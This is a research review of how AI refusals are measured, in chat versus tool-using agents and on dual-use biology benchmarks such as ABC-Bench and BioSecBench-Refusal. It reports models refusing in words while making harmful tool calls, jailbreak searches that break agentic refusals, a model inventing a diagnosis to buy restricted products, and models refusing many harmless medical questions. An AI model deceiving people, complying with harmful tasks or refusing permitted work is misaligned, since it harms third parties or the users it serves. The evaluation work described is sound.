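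Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, scored both what models did and what they wrote. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool for fetching a web page, the address of a relevant page, and 296 harmful requests. The models also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the cases where they called the tool in response to these requests. Those runs would count as refusals if scored only on the text, and as compliance if scored only on the calls. In the earlier *Mind the GAP* (2026), Arnold Cartagena and Ariane Teixeira also found that every model they tested sometimes refused in writing while making the forbidden call to a simulated tool.

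The opposite error is also possible, because a model can give a harmful answer without calling a tool. Mistral-7B called the web tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but when it made no call, it answered harmfully from memory 64.5% of the time. In all, 67.2% of the requests got a harmful response. If the KU Leuven parser counted every response without a call as a refusal, it may have counted some harmful prose answers as refusals, and the real drop would be larger than the table shows.

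The KU Leuven result has another problem. AgentHarm's requests are for actions, so a model without tools may decline because it cannot carry them out. Rodríguez and colleagues excluded replies that mentioned only the missing tools, but they kept refusals that gave no reason. By this definition, the eight models refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless versions of the tasks in conversation. The conversation rates for harmful requests therefore probably include some refusals that have nothing to do with harm.

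That matters most for small drops, such as Gemma-4-12B's 15.5 points. It cannot account for Llama-3.1-8B's drop. About 65% of that model's replies to harmful requests in conversation were refusals without a stated reason, and another 29% were refusals that explicitly cited harm. The 29% alone is three times the model's refusal rate when told to act.

### Why a model might detect harm and still act

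One explanation for the drop is that tools make a request look less harmful to the model. To test this, the KU Leuven team recorded the models' internal activations just before the first word of each response. They averaged the activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference:

harm direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

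The position of a new request's activation along this direction is a rough measure of how harmful the model represents the request to be. The researchers computed the direction from one part of the data and tested it on the rest.

When models had tools, their activations still contained information about whether a request was harmful. Along a direction learned from conversation, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

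Models began to refuse at higher harm readings when they had tools. In conversation, most models refused nearly every harmful request, including those with the lowest readings. With tools, refusals were rare below a certain reading and common above it. Rodríguez and colleagues define the refusal threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time, and it was higher with tools in all eight models. Refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 points among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, and by less among the most harmful third.

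In most of the models, tools lowered the harm reading for at least 81% of requests. But the shift along the harm direction was no larger than along typical random directions, which suggests that tools change the activations generally and don't specifically weaken the harm signal.

The harm direction captures whatever distinguishes AgentHarm's harmful tasks from its harmless ones, which may include wording as well as harm. A match between readings and refusals doesn't prove that this signal causes the refusals. The researchers could not tell which stage of training produced the higher threshold. They also switched off extended reasoning where possible, so models that reason before acting may behave differently.

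Refusals with tools were also easier to break. The KU Leuven team ran an automated jailbreak search with the same budget in both settings, using only requests that a model had refused in both. With tools, the search broke 83% to 100% of refusals in the Qwen, Llama and Ministral models and 20% to 25% in the two Gemma models. In conversation, it broke at most 25%, except in Ministral-3-8B, where it broke 92%. Each model's figure comes from only 8 to 12 requests, and the search aimed for a different output in each setting. Still, a jailbreak used on both a knowledge test and an agentic task may not remove refusals equally well from both.

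### The first step and the whole run

The rates in the KU Leuven table come from a model's first response. An agent may accept the opening request and refuse later, so the researchers also ran the eight models through complete AgentHarm tasks and counted the runs that ended in a refusal. The two refusal rates differed by 6.3 percentage points on average. Four models refused more over the whole run, and four refused less.

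Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of that average. It refused 7.5% of requests in its first response and 31.6% over the whole run. For the other seven models, the two rates differed by 3.8 points on average. The comparison is approximate, because the full runs used other prompts and fewer tools, and both rates include requests with hints, which the main experiment left out. But the study's most dramatic figure, Llama-3.1-8B's 9.6%, probably understates how often the model would refuse during a complete task.

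A model that accepts a harmful task may still fail to complete it. In runs where Llama-3.1-8B called the harmful tool, it met all of AgentHarm's criteria only 5.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for gpt-oss-20b. A tester who saw only Llama's low refusal rate could therefore overestimate its harm score.

The rise over a whole run was much larger for some phone agents, which operate apps by tapping and typing on the screen. For *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote misuse tasks in plain language, without a jailbreak, based on laws, regulations and published enforcement cases. The tasks include harassment, false information, fraud, fake reviews and purchases of controlled goods. The researchers tested nine models in three ways.

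The first-step test used 1,381 tasks. The model saw the phone's home screen and the instruction, and chose one action. The recorded test used 144 tasks and showed the model screenshots from a human's run, one at a time. It stopped at the first action that didn't match the recording. In the live test, five models worked through 50 tasks on real phones. A person reviewed every action and blocked the final harmful ones, such as sending an abusive message, but the blocked actions still counted as completed.

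| Model | Refused at first step | Refused, recorded test | Refused, live phone | Completed, live phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 37.9% | 38.2% | 76.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 15.3% | not run | not run |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 8.3% | 20.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2% | 2.8% | not run | not run |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.0% |
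| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 78.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | not run | not run |

On live phones, all three commercial models refused at least twice as often over the whole run as at the first step. Sun and colleagues conclude that a first-step test underestimates how often an agent ultimately refuses. Some of the rise follows from the definitions, because a refusal at the first step also counts as a refusal for the whole run, so the whole-run rate can't be lower for the same tasks and behavior.

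Much of the rise could still come from the choice of tasks. The live test used only 50. The recorded test also allowed refusals after the first step, yet rates there hardly rose for most models and fell for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five models did the same 50 tasks in both tests. They refused 55 times in the live test and, based on the reported agreement between the two tests, roughly 34 times in the recorded one. The three commercial models' average rates over all 144 recorded tasks would predict only about 26 refusals, so the 50 live tasks seem to have been somewhat more likely to draw refusals than the full set. The remaining difference, between about 34 and 55, arose on identical tasks. The recorded test may miss late refusals because it stops as soon as the model takes a different route from the human.

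GPT-5.4-medium completed three of the 50 live tasks, refused 38 and failed the other nine without refusing. Its raw score is 6%, but it scored 25% on the tasks it didn't refuse, of which there were only 12. If it could have completed every task it refused, its true score would be 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 43 of the tasks it didn't refuse. It is therefore unclear from the live results whether GPT-5.4-medium is much worse at operating a phone or much less willing to do these tasks.

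The phone study also supports the view that models can identify harm without refusing. Sun and colleagues reworded the 144 recorded tasks as questions, asking whether each was harmful and why. Qwen3.5-Plus identified 93.1% of them as harmful but refused only 2.2% of tasks at the first step. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B identified 68.8%, called none of 144 harmless tasks harmful, and refused none of the tasks. The question directs a model's attention to harm, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have considered harm while working. But when the researchers strengthened activity associated with harmful requests inside GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, its refusal rate rose from zero to over 60%, while its success rate on ordinary phone tasks fell from 61.2% to 59.7%. The model evidently had the capacity to refuse, but ordinary task instructions didn't activate it enough.

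### When tools bring more refusals

*Same Biology, Different Scores* reports refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed a model's tool interface. The paper introduces DISSECT, a set of nine agentic biosecurity tasks. Two matched pairs, one in molecular biology and one in biosecurity reasoning, test the same science with and without a requirement to write and run code.

The researchers found that scores dropped steeply when models had to use code. The ranking of models could also change, so the apparent leader in biology depended on whether the test involved code. On tasks that needed mostly reasoning, code tools could make performance worse.

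The study presents these findings as preliminary, and with only two matched pairs, one unusual task could produce much of the pattern. Refusals also complicate its main comparison. If the tool interface sets them off, they contribute to any drop in performance between the version without code and the version with code, and can be mistaken for failures of programming or tool use. The KU Leuven design suggests separating the two causes by adding a version in which the model can see the tools but only needs to answer in prose. Refusals in that version can't be coding failures. Testers would also need to check whether the model itself refused or a provider's filter stopped the request.

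Chemistry provides more data on refusals that rise. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* put the same 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first directly and then through five harnesses built for scientific work. Each figure is the average share of explicit refusals over three runs, without a jailbreak:

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
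| No harness | 98.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% | 46.0% |
| CACTUS | 82.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 58.0% |
| ChemToolAgent | 84.0% | 72.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Biomni | 78.0% | 83.3% | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| STELLA | 95.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| DrugAgent | 18.7% | 39.3% | 25.3% | 8.7% |

For the three older models, every harness reduced refusals. For GPT-6-Luna, three of the five harnesses increased them, by 11 to 19 points. The model's refusal rate without a harness varied between runs, with a standard error of five points, so the increase with ChemToolAgent is clearer than the other two. The requests were identical throughout, so neither their subject nor their wording can explain why the same harness had opposite effects on GPT-5.2 and GPT-6-Luna.

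Besides tools, a harness adds instructions, context and repeated calls to the model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tools. A harness can also change ability. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% without a harness, 76% with STELLA and 28% with DrugAgent, which also made it much less likely to refuse. If a tester used DrugAgent for an agentic task and no harness for the knowledge test, the drop in refusals would tend to shrink the measured gap, and the drop in ability would tend to widen it.

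With DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna refused 8.7% of the requests, but this low refusal rate did not make harmful answers more common. The judges rated only 1.3% of its responses as harmful successes.

### What could reconcile the results

The kind of tool probably matters. The KU Leuven researchers supplied functions that could carry out the harmful request, and refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 points. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models that can process images much less dangerous tools for zooming, labeling images, reading text and running code on an image. Every model refused the same harmful requests less often with these tools than without them, but the drops were smaller. Refusals fell by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4, 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the largest drop. The two studies also tested different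 sets of models, so the tools may not explain all of the difference between their results.

In this study's five commercial models, tools reduced refusals by 3.8 points with a short prompt and by 4.2 with a detailed one, while changing the prompt alone changed them by at most half a point. The researchers also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. Refusals hardly changed, so what the zoom tool showed wasn't the main cause of the drop.

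The wording of a request can have a larger effect than its topic. Nawal and colleagues divided 147 of their requests into a topic, an operation (such as explaining how to make something) and a modifier such as "step by step", then neutralized each part separately. Changing the operation altered the rate of tool calls by 19 points on average, compared with eight for the topic and seven for the modifier. Some of the difference AgentHarm found between chatbots and agents could therefore come from chat versions asking for instructions instead of action.

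The subject of the request still matters, and its effect depends on the model. The KU Leuven researchers repeated a smaller version of their experiment with 250 requests to send someone's private information to an unauthorized person. Llama-3.1-70B refused 96.4% of these in conversation and 22.0% when told to act. That is a drop of 74 points, compared with 28 on AgentHarm. For gpt-oss-20b, the drop was 20 points on AgentHarm but only 4 on the privacy requests, too small to distinguish from chance. Neither experiment provides much guidance on biology, the subject DISSECT covers.

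Whether refusals rise or fall during a run may depend on when the harm becomes visible. Takehi and colleagues found that, on requests a model had refused without tools, it was more likely to comply the more tool calls it made. They suggest that the original request gets buried under tool output, and found that repeating it just before the final answer made refusals more common. The link between calls and compliance is weaker evidence for this explanation, since a model that is going to refuse would probably stop calling tools early anyway.

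In that experiment, the harmful aim was already in the opening request and image, so a longer run could only distract the model from it. Many of the phone tasks start with an ordinary-looking action, such as sending a message or writing a review, and the harm lies in the content or purpose. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks but only 1.4% of fraud tasks, and Seed-2.0-Pro refused 11.5% and 2.8%. An agent that overlooks the purpose at first may notice it when it has to type the message. This would fit the higher refusal rates on live phones, but confirming it would require a record of the step at which each refusal occurred.

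Models don't always refuse later in a task, even when new warning signs appear. In a separate case study, Sun and colleagues asked models to buy combinations of products that could yield toxic or explosive materials. GPT-5.4-medium, which had refused 76% of the live tasks, did not refuse at any step. Neither did Claude Opus 4.8, which invented a diagnosis to get a prescription required for one purchase.

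With so much variation, testers can't correct an agentic score using a refusal rate measured in conversation. Suppose that Gemma-4-12B could complete 60% of a set of harmful tasks, that it refuses 78.0% of them when told to act, and that refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Its raw score would be 13.2%. Dividing that score by the 22.0% of tasks it accepted recovers the 60%, but dividing it by the 6.5% of requests it accepted in conversation gives about 203%.

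## ABC-Bench: how to score biology agents that refuse some tasks

To correct an agentic score for refusals, a tester needs a refusal count from the same task. ABC-Bench reports one for each of its three tasks. Some models refused every attempt at one task and none at another, and some refused half their attempts but did very well on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks either first or sixth of eight models on one task, depending on how the tester scores refusals.

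### Tasks, experts and the refusal count

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, designed the tasks as steps towards obtaining a piece of viral DNA. In Fragment Design, an agent divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a synthesis company could make and a laboratory could join. Screening Evasion tests whether an agent can get a sequence past the software these companies use to catch dangerous orders. In the robot task, the agent writes the program a robot follows to join the pieces.

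Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. Each submission scored between 0 and 1, with partial credit for each criterion it met. For comparison, biologists who knew Python and had a PhD or similar experience tried the tasks without AI, with up to five hours for each. They averaged 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on Screening Evasion and 0.20 on the robot task.

ABC-Bench counts an attempt as a refusal if the provider's interface returns a refusal error, or if the agent cites safety concerns and submits nothing or only part of an answer. A language model searched the transcripts for the second kind. The count therefore combines provider blocks, model refusals and some partial compliance.

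| Model | Refused, Fragment Design | Refused, Screening Evasion | Refused, robot task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 90% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 100% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues worded the screening task to hide its purpose, but according to the paper, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models identified it and refused. The robot task drew refusals only from GPT-5.4, so refusals explain almost none of the range in scores on that task, which ran from 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

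Liu and colleagues exclude refused attempts from their published scores, which they call "refusal-corrected". They don't argue for this choice, but it suits a capability benchmark, because a refused attempt gives little evidence of what the model can do. Wintermute and colleagues also exclude refused runs from their pass rates.

### Three scores for the same attempts

Fragment Design is the most useful task for comparing scoring rules, because four of the models refused a large share of attempts but not all. Liu and colleagues published the refusal rates and the scores with refusals excluded. The other two columns are calculated from these figures. The raw score counts refusals as zero, and the bounds run from the raw score to the raw score plus the refusal rate.

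| Model | Refused | Refusals excluded | Refusals as zero | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
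| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.85 |

Claude Opus 4, for example, averaged 0.71 on the 48% of attempts it answered and refused the other 52%. Its average over all attempts is 0.34 if refusals score 0, with an upper bound of 0.86 if they score 1.

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first when refusals are excluded and sixth when they are scored as zero. Scoring them as zero also puts both it and GPT-5.4 behind Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Within the bounds, Claude Opus 4.6 could rank anywhere from first to last, because Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 might also be much better than their raw scores.

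The bounds settle some comparisons. Even if every refused attempt had earned a perfect score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have scored at most 0.85, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.96. The counted refusals therefore can't explain why the newer model did worse. It may have been worse at this task under these conditions, or it may have held back on some attempts without mentioning safety, in which case those attempts would not have been counted as refusals.

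Liu and colleagues report Claude Opus 4.6's score as 1.00 ± 0.00. The standard error is zero because every answered attempt was perfect, but it excludes the 58% of attempts that the model refused. They mark the score as low-confidence, as they do whenever a model refused at least half its attempts. GPT-5.4's score isn't marked, although its bounds are 28 points apart. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports "a perfect score across all runs" for Claude Opus 4.6 and doesn't mention the refusals.

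### The comparison with experts

The scoring rule also affects how far ahead of human experts the models appear. On Fragment Design, Claude Opus 4 scores 0.71 when refusals are excluded, more than twice the experts' mean of 0.33, but only 0.34 when refusals count as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.35) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.42) are also within one standard error (0.12) of the experts' mean when refusals count as zero.

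That mean comes from very uneven scores, which can be reconstructed from the published percentiles. Twelve experts attempted Fragment Design. Kimi K2.5's 0.75 beat 58% of them, or seven people, and Qwen3.5's 0.76 beat 92%, or eleven, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score also beat only eleven, so one expert had a perfect score too. These five experts' scores account for the group's entire mean, so the other seven must have scored at or very near zero. The published standard error is consistent with this split.

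If so, the median expert scored about zero. Liu and colleagues report that all the models they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but on Fragment Design a model needed only a little partial credit to do so. Even a model that refused nine attempts in ten could have done it. Counting refusals as zero would halve the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but leave both at the 58th percentile, because no expert scored between zero and about 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would drop from the 92nd percentile to the 58th.

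The experts' scores may also understate their ability. Liu and colleagues point out that biologists would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool, not by writing a Python script, and that several experts made coding errors.

### When a model refuses everything

GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models answered none of the Screening Evasion attempts, so their raw score is 0, their score on answered attempts is undefined, and their bounds run from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4 answered about a tenth of the attempts, too few for Liu and colleagues to publish a score, and its bounds are about 0.9 apart. The claim that every model beat the median expert can therefore apply to only four of the eight models on this task.

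Readers could easily mistake a zero for inability. It would rank Claude Opus 4.6 below Claude Sonnet 4, which refused nothing and scored 0.39, even though Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on answered attempts at both other tasks. Those higher scores make it likely that Claude Opus 4.6 could do at least part of the screening task, but they are only indirect evidence. Recognizing the task's purpose isn't evidence of being able to do it.

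Testing a similar model under conditions where it does attempt the task provides more useful evidence. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filter switched off. The version it ran on ABC-Bench wholly or partly refused 23% of Screening Evasion attempts, and SecureBio judged its performance strong. We can't infer GPT-5.4's score from this because the models differ, but refusals leave only 23 points of the closely related model's score unknown, rather than all 100.

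Total refusals can also distort an average over several models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared biology novices who could use AI models with novices who could use only the internet, and also tested the models alone. On Long-Form Virology, a multistep design task, they tested four models and scored refusals as zero. Two models refused most or all of the prompts. If both had refused everything, the four-model average could not have exceeded 0.50, even if the other two had perfect scores. Novices scored 0.534 with AI access and 0.582 without it, so both groups would have beaten that average.

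Long-Form Virology was one of only two tests in the study on which novices with AI access outscored the average model. Refusals affected this comparison, and so did a mistake in the human participants' instructions, which left out one requirement. The graders therefore applied fewer criteria to the participants' final part than to the models'.

A raw score is also a poor estimate of what a user can obtain, because a user who meets a refusal can ask another model or do some of the work alone. In the study, novices with access to several AI models averaged 0.778 on Fragment Design, compared with 0.167 for novices without them. Claude Opus 4, one of the models available for part of the study, had a raw score of 0.34 in Liu and colleagues' tests.

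### Which attempts the model answered

Leaving out refusals gives a fair estimate only if the answered attempts resemble the refused ones. Otherwise, the estimate can be badly wrong. On AgentHarm's private tasks, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the tasks it answered fell from 91% to 37%.

How reliable the 1.00 estimate is for Claude Opus 4.6 on Fragment Design depends on how the refusals were spread across DNA sequences. Suppose there were ten sequences and ten runs, and the model refused 58 of the 100 attempts. If the refusals were scattered and the model answered every sequence at least once, then it solved all ten, and 1.00 is a well-supported estimate. If it refused the same five sequences every time and eight of the other attempts, half the sequences are untested, and its average over all ten could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00. Liu and colleagues mention that some models refused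 certain variants in some runs and completed them in others, but they don't give the breakdown by sequence that would distinguish these cases.

Another check is to see how other models did on the items one model refused. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to medical questions. Most of the questions are harmless, but Claude Fable 5 refused many of them, while GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused almost none.

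On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Claude Fable 5 refused 222 questions and got 36 wrong. Its raw score of 79.7% was the lowest of the four models, but its 96.6% on the questions it answered was the highest. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions it refused or got wrong. At most 36 of those 215 were wrong answers, so at least 179 of the 222 refused questions (81%) were ones that every other model got right.

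The refused questions were evidently not much harder than the rest, so Claude Fable 5's true score is probably near the top of its bounds (79.7% to 97.2%). This doesn't show that it knows more than GPT-5, which scored 96.0%. To match GPT-5, it would have needed to answer about 93% of the refused questions correctly.

The evidence is weaker for PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts. Claude Fable 5 refused 200 of the 1,000 questions and scored 81.3% on the other 800, while the other models answered all 1,000 and scored 71.7% to 76.6%. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude from these scores that Claude Fable 5 is ahead, but if the refused questions were harder than average, the other models would also have scored higher on the remaining 800. Scoring all four models on those 800 questions would remove this problem.

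Refusals can change the mix of subjects a score covers, even when they don't change the difficulty. On MedQA, basic-science questions made up 92% of the questions Claude Fable 5 refused but 45% of those it answered. Its 96.6% score therefore gives more weight to clinical questions than a score on the full test would.

The most extreme example was a test of rare-disease diagnosis, in which Claude Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases. With a more neutral prompt, it answered 104 of the 1,115 cases it had refused, and its first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of them. The other models' first diagnoses were right in 20.9% to 27.7% of the full set. Okonkwo and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, since Claude Fable 5's refusals determined which 104 cases it was scored on.

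### Refusals that still earn points

Counting refusals as zero assumes that they contain nothing of value, and the lower bound also depends on this assumption. SecureBio's test of the GPT-5.5 checkpoint (a version saved during development) contradicts it, because the model usually submitted a partly correct answer even when it refused the Screening Evasion task.

The effect was stronger in ABLE, a set of nine tasks in which an agent plans a protein design project and carries out parts of it with specialized biological AI models. The checkpoint often said it could not help, offered a safer alternative, and then produced work that met some of the original task's criteria. On one task, every run contained a refusal statement, but the average score was still above zero. On several tasks, the raw score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. Perfect scores on all the runs without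 a refusal would only equal that share, so some runs with a refusal must have earned points.

"Refusals as zero" can mean two things. A tester can set every refused run to zero, as SecureBio did for one version of its ABC-Bench results, or grade whatever the agent submitted, as SecureBio did for the raw ABLE scores. With the second method, the average includes any credit that refused runs earned, as AgentHarm's harm score does.

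The GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused 23% of Screening Evasion attempts. If those attempts earned 0.40 on average (a hypothetical figure), setting them to zero would lower the score by about 0.09. Keeping their grades also gives a better lower bound on ability, because the model did produce that work.

Excluding refused runs throws away evidence of ability. If a model states a refusal in every run but still completes half the task each time, no runs are left to score, even though the transcripts show that the model can do at least half the task.

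### The same problem on question tests

Testers also differ in how they treat refusals on the Virology Capabilities Test. Reflection AI scores refusals as wrong answers and does not count them separately. SecureBio counts them and found none from the GPT-5.5 checkpoint, so the checkpoint's score of 52.0% is the same however refusals are scored. Beam also scored 52%, but the two scores are hard to compare because Beam answered 107 text-only questions from a later release, while the checkpoint answered 322 questions, some with images.

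On SecureBio's three other question tests, some models did better than the checkpoint on the questions they answered but refused more of them:

| Question test | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Models with higher scores on answered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0%, refused none | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2%, refused none | Claude Opus 4 (refused over half) |
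| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7%, refused 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (refused over 90%), GPT-5.4 (refused 35%) |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2%, refused 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%), GPT-5.2 (56.2%), each refusing about 16% |

On the molecular biology test, the ranking depends on how refusals are scored. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than the checkpoint on the questions it answered. But it refused more than half the questions, so if refusals count as wrong, its score must be below 50%, which is lower than the checkpoint's 56.2%. Neither ranking shows which model knows more molecular biology.

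A moderate refusal rate can have the same effect, as it does on World-Class Biology. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered, or about 48% if refusals count as zero. SecureBio doesn't specify whether the checkpoint's 53.2% counts its few refusals as zero, but with refusals as zero, its score is at least 50.6% either way. GPT-5.4 is therefore ahead of the checkpoint when refusals are excluded but behind it when they count as zero.

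### The same models on both kinds of test

Claude Opus 4's refusals seem to depend more on the subject than on whether the model was answering questions or acting. It refused over half of the questions on routine molecular biology and 52% of Fragment Design attempts. It refused over 90% of the questions on dangerous pathogens and 90% of Screening Evasion attempts. It refused no attempts at the robot task. A tester who compared the pathogen questions with the robot task would find a very low raw knowledge score and an agentic score of 0.93. Comparing a mild question test with Screening Evasion would instead lower the agentic score relative to the knowledge score.

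For GPT-5.4, the published figures are complete enough to calculate the measured gap. The table subtracts its score on each ABC-Bench task from its score on World-Class Biology, in percentage points:

| Agentic task | Gap, refusals as zero | Gap, refusals excluded | Bounds on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | −17 | −34 | −45 to −1 |
| Robot task | −18 | −16 | −28 to −2 |
| Screening Evasion | +48 | No score | −52 to +64 |

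On Fragment Design and the robot task, the gap is negative under every rule, meaning that GPT-5.4 scored higher as an agent than on the questions. No assumption about the refused items reverses this, although the upper bounds are close to zero. The sizes of these gaps mean little, because World-Class Biology is a very hard test and, unlike ABC-Bench, gives no partial credit.

On Screening Evasion, counting refusals as zero produces the familiar pattern of a model that knows a lot but can't act on it. The whole 48-point gap comes from a task GPT-5.4 never attempted, and the bounds are consistent with a large gap in either direction.

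### Publishing the score with its refusal rate

Readers can work out all three scores if a developer publishes the refusal rate alongside either the raw score or the score on answered items. Reflection AI published the refusal rate and both of these scores for Beam on World-Class Biology. Excluding refusals moved Beam from eighth to sixth of 13 models. Its refusal rate was only 4.9%, so its bounds run from 37.9% to 42.8%. Even if Beam had answered every refused question correctly, it would have stayed behind Kimi K3 (47.9%) and Qwen 3.8 Max (43.4%).

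The same report is less informative about the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test because Reflection AI did not count refusals on it. Beam came first with 61%, but the top five models were within one percentage point of each other. Each model answered 100 questions three times, so one point is three responses. A few uncounted refusals by any of the other four could have determined their order.

A refusal rate from another test can't fill this gap. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests in BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether models decline the right biological questions, but 4.9% of the questions in World-Class Biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk requests and answered 99% of the safe ones. The high-risk requests were chosen for their danger, and most questions in a knowledge test are much milder.

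Different reports may also grade the same task differently. In Reflection AI's version of Fragment Design, a submission must meet all four criteria to pass. Liu and colleagues give partial credit, so a model that met three of four equally weighted criteria every time would average 0.75, while Reflection AI would score it at zero. Beam's 82.1% therefore can't be ranked against the scores of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested, no matter how one counts its single refusal.

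## BioSecBench-Refusal: separating provider blocks from model refusals

ABC-Bench counts errors from the provider's interface and objections from the model as the same kind of refusal. Both stop the user, but only the objections are evidence of how the model behaves. BioSecBench-Refusal, which Wintermute and colleagues released in July 2026, counts the two separately, as provider blocks and model refusals. In most of the systems they tested, provider blocks far outnumbered model refusals.

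### Routine tasks and concealed hazards

Fourteen subject-matter experts wrote the benchmark's 107 tasks. The 61 routine tasks are analyses adapted from published research, and many contain alarming vocabulary. In one, the user requests short proteins that bind to a snake toxin, as an antivenom developer might. The other 46 are fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data. In one, the user wants help producing an unnamed protein, and only the sequence in the file reveals that it is a toxin.

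Each of the 16 combinations of model and harness ran every task three times, making 183 attempts at routine tasks and 138 at concealed-hazard tasks. Eight of the combinations use Anthropic's models, four use OpenAI's, two use xAI's and two use Google's.

A program first searches each transcript for signs of a provider block, which are stock sentences from OpenAI and xAI and a stop code from Anthropic. The program also sets aside technical failures, such as errors in the harness. A language model then reads the remaining transcripts in full and decides whether the agent declined the task. BioSecBench-Refusal reports both blocks and model refusals as shares of all attempts, so they can be added.

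The paper lists no such signature for Google, although it reports that all four companies run filters. The benchmark counts empty runs as not blocked, so it would miss any Google block that returned an empty result. The rates for the two Gemini models may therefore be too low.

### What the filter hides about the model

Total refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed-hazard tasks. Anthropic's Opus models had the highest rates on both. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused 4%. At those rates, an agent that could solve every routine task would have scored at most 56%, and the filter would account for 40 of the 44 percentage points lost.

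GPT-5.5 saw only the 60% of attempts that got past the filter, and it refused about 7% of those, or 4% of all attempts. With the filter switched off, its refusal rate could be anywhere from 4%, if it accepted every attempt the filter had blocked, to 44%, if it refused them all.

In a second version of the test, Wintermute and colleagues asked agents to judge whether each task should be accepted, without carrying it out. For GPT-5.5, the filter again blocked 40% of routine tasks, but the model was much more cautious when asked to look for risks, and its own refusals rose to 20%.

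### Do filters respond to wording or to danger?

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals mostly follow the surface wording of a request, citing a correlation of 0.91 between refusal rates on the two sets of tasks. That figure compares the 16 combinations with one another, so it shows that systems that refuse many routine tasks also refuse many concealed-hazard tasks, but not what triggers the refusals. Filters that blocked requests at random, some often and some rarely, would produce the same correlation. The 16 points also aren't independent, since half of them come from one company.

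A better argument for their reading is that nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed-hazard tasks. A system that recognized the hidden hazards should have done the opposite. The difference also grew with the task's biosafety level, from level 1 to level 3. A filter that checks only the opening request can't react to a hazard in a file that the agent hasn't opened yet.

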